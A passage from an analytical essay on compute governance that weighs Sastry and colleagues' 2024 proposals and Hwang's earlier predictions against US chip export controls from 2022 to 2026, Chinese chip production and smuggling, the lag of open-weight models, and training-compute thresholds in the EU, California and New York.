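Sastry and colleagues take seriously critics' objections that compute governance would give governments too much information and too much control. Reports from cloud companies could expose customers' private activities or trade secrets, and a regulator's database of the most advanced projects would attract spies. An attacker could gain control of a remote switch for disabling chips. They also cite the writers Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard on the risks of central control. Large companies might capture the regulator, or a government might use its authority to suppress dissent.

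Their main safeguard is to leave ordinary computing alone. They estimate that AI chips for data centers made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They would also limit identity checks to customers who buy very large amounts of computing power. Their example is 10^26 operations, the threshold in a 2023 American executive order, which they say would cost at least $100 million. Their own assumptions put the cost at about $520 million, and give roughly $100 million for GPT-4, which used a fifth as much computation. The higher cost strengthens their point that no consumer would be affected.

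The other safeguards limit what officials may do. Governments should reserve these controls for harms too large to repair or compensate for afterward, and review them at least once a year. Whistleblower protections and independent inspectors would guard against abuse. New technology might let a data center prove it followed the rules without revealing anything else, perhaps by sending a single yes-or-no answer.

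These measures address the privacy objection better than the objection about power. Exempting phones and laptops protects most people from surveillance, but whoever ran a chip reserve would still decide which companies could build the most capable AI. Legal procedures can restrain such an authority only where courts and legislatures are strong enough to enforce them. The exemption also narrows Hwang's original program. He had hoped that hardware policy could also deal with cameras that recognize faces and products with biased models, but Sastry and colleagues leave out the small chips in consumer devices that such a policy would need to cover.

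### Citation and influence

The 2024 paper credits Hwang in its first footnote as "among the first to highlight" the significance of compute for AI governance, though in less detail. The footnote does not attribute any particular property or policy to him.

When Sastry and colleagues name their inspirations, they credit sources other than Hwang. They took the emphasis on visibility and enforcement from Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources, and the emphasis on allocation from the idea that societies should develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. For the chip registry, they cite work from 2023. The registry also resembles the database of computing resources in the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, and Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield helped write both that report and the 2024 paper. The similarity between Hwang's three properties and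 the 2024 paper's four may therefore reflect his influence, or several people may have noticed the same facts about chips.

The influence of OpenAI's 2018 analysis is easier to trace. Ahmed and Wahed take their account of the growth in computing power from it. They also use its dates for the spread of large GPU clusters to explain why the effect they measured grew after 2016.

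## How the paper's claims fared as governments acted on chips

The United States was already using chips as leverage over AI when Sastry and colleagues argued for doing so in 2024. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began requiring licenses to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines needed to make them. Successive administrations have since tightened these rules, loosened them and tightened them again. The rules are the best available test of Hwang's claim that hardware gives governments a point of control.

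### American controls from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of their links to other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. It also covered equipment for plants that make processors at 16 nanometers or below. Officials said they wanted to keep China from using advanced computing for weapons and military supercomputers. BIS extended the controls to chips made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, under which goods made abroad with American technology can need an American license. This gave Washington legal leverage over TSMC that was missing from Hwang's account. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted their own exports of chipmaking machines, a part of the supply chain Hwang had left out.

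Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links between chips. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought those chips under the controls too, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies needed to make their own AI chips.

The Biden administration's last major step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and the weights of some models. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The administration also quickly reversed its policy on the H20, halting sales in April 2025 and allowing them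 again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

A larger concession followed Trump's October 2025 summit with Xi Jinping. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Trump announced in December that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the US government. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications for such chips case by case. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for looser controls, arguing that American companies would hold back Chinese rivals by competing with them abroad. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China in November 2026 even though it had American approval.

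By then attention had moved from selling chips to renting them. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still use one over the internet if the chip stayed in another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International filled data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies. Pressure to act grew in November 2026, when Huang resigned briefly over a scandal about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

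The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route on November 19 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to a company based in, or owned from, China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Existing data centers that want to continue such services have 90 days to obtain a license. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online stores, are exempt. The rule also requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the required reports are filed. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries.

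The cutoff for a significant volume is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the cutoff is roughly 760 H100s, a small fraction of the 20,000-chip cluster that Sastry and colleagues used as an example. Data centers networked to work as one are counted together.

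The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. The government never enforced those controls, which were its one attempt to license the export of trained models, so American policy still depends on hardware much as Hwang recommended.

The history also supports Farrell and Newman's point that a state needs institutions able to use its leverage, because the United States had the legal means to act well before its agencies agreed to use them. In an unusual announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce blocked action on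 Megaspeed for months.

### What China made and what it obtained

China responded to the controls with its own restrictions. In 2023 it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, which it suspended after the summit. Chinese regulators also discouraged companies from buying the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

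Chinese production has grown, but from a low base. In 2023 the foundry SMIC made a 7-nanometer processor for a Huawei phone without the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines, which China has never been able to buy. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 units of its leading chip in 2026. Some of Huawei's output relied on foreign-made silicon. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that Huawei had used intermediaries to get more than two million pieces of processor silicon from TSMC.

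Estimates of smuggling vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington institute, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis has counted more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China. That would be about 1.2 million chips at the power use Sastry and colleagues gave for H100 clusters, or fewer if many are newer models that use more power.

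Even the lower estimates count against Hwang's claim that hardware is easy to monitor, at least after it leaves the factory. Nvidia has now taken on some of the tracking itself. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that the company will require firms that rent out its chips to verify who their users are and where they are. Nvidia announced this four years after the first controls, on the day before Huang was due to begin a series of congressional hearings.

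### How far Chinese models are behind

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones. For each major open-weight model, he looked for the date on which a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier.

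The gap is wider in some fields and on some types of test. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that the leading open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for as easily.

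Four years of chip controls have not steadily widened the gap between open-weight models and the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026 on its general index of ability. In cybersecurity, the gap seems to have narrowed. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months for recent models, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

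These figures don't isolate the effect of the controls, because they compare open models with closed ones and leave out stronger models that companies keep private. In Raschka's results, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far behind as Kimi, although no export rule limits Amazon's access to chips. Skill, money and business strategy evidently affect the gap too.

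### Whether the controls slowed China or helped its substitutes

The case that export controls slowed China rests more on how much computing power it has than on how good its best models are. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they would have had little reason to do if they could get enough good ones at home. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or canceled since the November rule, which suggests how much they relied on foreign data centers. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that when Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity so quickly that it stopped accepting new subscriptions within three days. Krywko does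 not blame export controls, but a company short of chips can build a strong model and still be unable to serve everyone who wants it.

In *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, however, Castellano (2026) argues that Washington may be giving Huawei, Cambricon and others a market, which subsidies never could. Chinese chip designers once had to persuade customers to give up Nvidia's better hardware and familiar software. With Nvidia gone, customers have to adapt their programs to Chinese chips, and each customer that does makes those chips more useful to the next. One example is Cambricon, which Hwang mentioned in 2018 as a startup that had just raised $100 million in a round led by a Chinese state fund. In the first half of 2025, its revenue rose more than fortyfold, to 2.9 billion yuan (about $400 million).

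DeepSeek fits Hwang's warning more closely, since he expected restrictions to encourage methods that need less computation rather than the development of rival chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, the chips that Nvidia had slowed down for China. Its engineers rearranged the computation to reduce delays from the slow links between chips, and activated only a small part of the network for each piece of text. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments.

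Both accounts are probably partly right. China had been paying to build a chip industry since 2014, so the controls did not create that ambition, but they did give Chinese chipmakers customers. Every AI company has reason to save computation, and DeepSeek published its efficient methods, so American companies with more chips could use them too. Efficiency lets China do more with the chips it has, but having more chips is still an advantage. Hwang warned of a real drawback of the controls, but so far it has not been large enough to cancel their effect.

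### Training-compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have also used computing power to decide which developers must follow safety rules. The main laws count the operations used to train a model:

| Measure | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
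| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025, with no federal statute in its place |

European law presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", and the developer must assess and reduce serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California requires developers of models above its threshold to publish information about those models and report critical safety incidents. The state's heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

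Critics object that a fixed compute threshold soon stops identifying the models that matter, and DeepSeek is their best example. Its V3 model used 37 billion weights for each token (a word or piece of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the counting method OpenAI used in 2018, that is 37 billion × 2 × 3 × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones. DeepSeek then turned V3 into a reasoning model, R1, with additional training that it said cost only $294,000. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind the best closed models at its release in January 2025. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

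None of these laws counts the extra computation a model can use when it is run, which weakens the thresholds further, as Ord had argued. Newer models also do not always take more computation to train. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Anyone who downloads a model can use more computation to run it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

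Defenders reply that a threshold is only a first filter, meant to spare small developers and identify models that need a closer look. The European Commission can classify a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk based on other factors, such as its abilities or number of users, and can change the threshold. California requires yearly advice on whether to update its definitions. These provisions answer the objection only if officials notice important models below the threshold, which requires testing what models can do as well as counting operations.

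The November export rule limits the capacity of a data center instead of the size of a training run, which avoids part of the problem because the limit also covers inference. It is strict about training too, since 760 H100s running at a third of their rated speed would need about fifteen months to perform 10^25 operations. But inference is easier to divide among unconnected data centers, because copies of a model can work independently, so SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train at home and run their models overseas.

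### The technical predictions

Hwang was unsure whether specialized chips would displace GPUs, and so far they have done so only partly. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia supplied over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and that Google's and Amazon's own chips made up much of the rest. FPGAs, which Hwang considered as promising as ASICs, have remained marginal. He expected most training to stay on GPUs in the near term, but Google now trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic uses both Google's and Amazon's chips. The use of these chips has not weakened governments' leverage over manufacturing, because TSMC makes them too.

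Inference has moved onto devices, as Hwang forecast, but only for small models. Apple's phones run a language model with about three billion weights and send harder requests to Apple's servers. Processing simple tasks on the phone protects privacy for those tasks, but the most capable models remain in data centers.

Models wired permanently into chips took longer to arrive. In February 2026 the Canadian startup Taalas introduced a chip with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, built into its circuits, and reported that it generates about 17,000 tokens per second for each user. Hwang had worried that nobody could repair such a model without replacing the chip. Taalas's chip accepts small sets of additional weights that adjust the model's behavior, and the company says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months. Deeper flaws would still require replacing the chip, but this one runs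 in servers, where the owner can replace it more easily than in a product already sold to consumers.

Hwang's prediction that computation would replace data has held up well in reasoning models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, without human examples of reasoning. The model attempted mathematics and programming problems many times, a program checked the answers, and training reinforced the successful attempts. Its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. The method turned out to work wherever a computer can check the result, whereas Hwang had thought self-play would suit only tasks in which programs compete. People still had to supply the problems, and the model had first learned language from an enormous amount of human writing.

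Hwang was further off in thinking that learning from few examples might reduce the need for computing power. Large language models can often pick up a task from one or two examples, but they gained that ability through some of the largest training runs ever.

Chip manufacturing has become even more concentrated. In the third quarter of 2025, according to the market researcher TrendForce, TSMC had 71 percent of the foundry market, Samsung 6.8, SMIC 5.1, UMC 4.2 and GlobalFoundries 3.6. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for these five is

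71² + 6.8² + 5.1² + 4.2² + 3.6² ≈ 5,144

compared with 3,719 for the 2016 shares in Hwang's paper. The older figures left out Samsung, and leaving it out again would raise the new score to about 5,870. TSMC and UMC together now hold 75 percent of the market, up from 68, so the supply of AI chips depends more heavily on Taiwan than it did when Hwang wrote.
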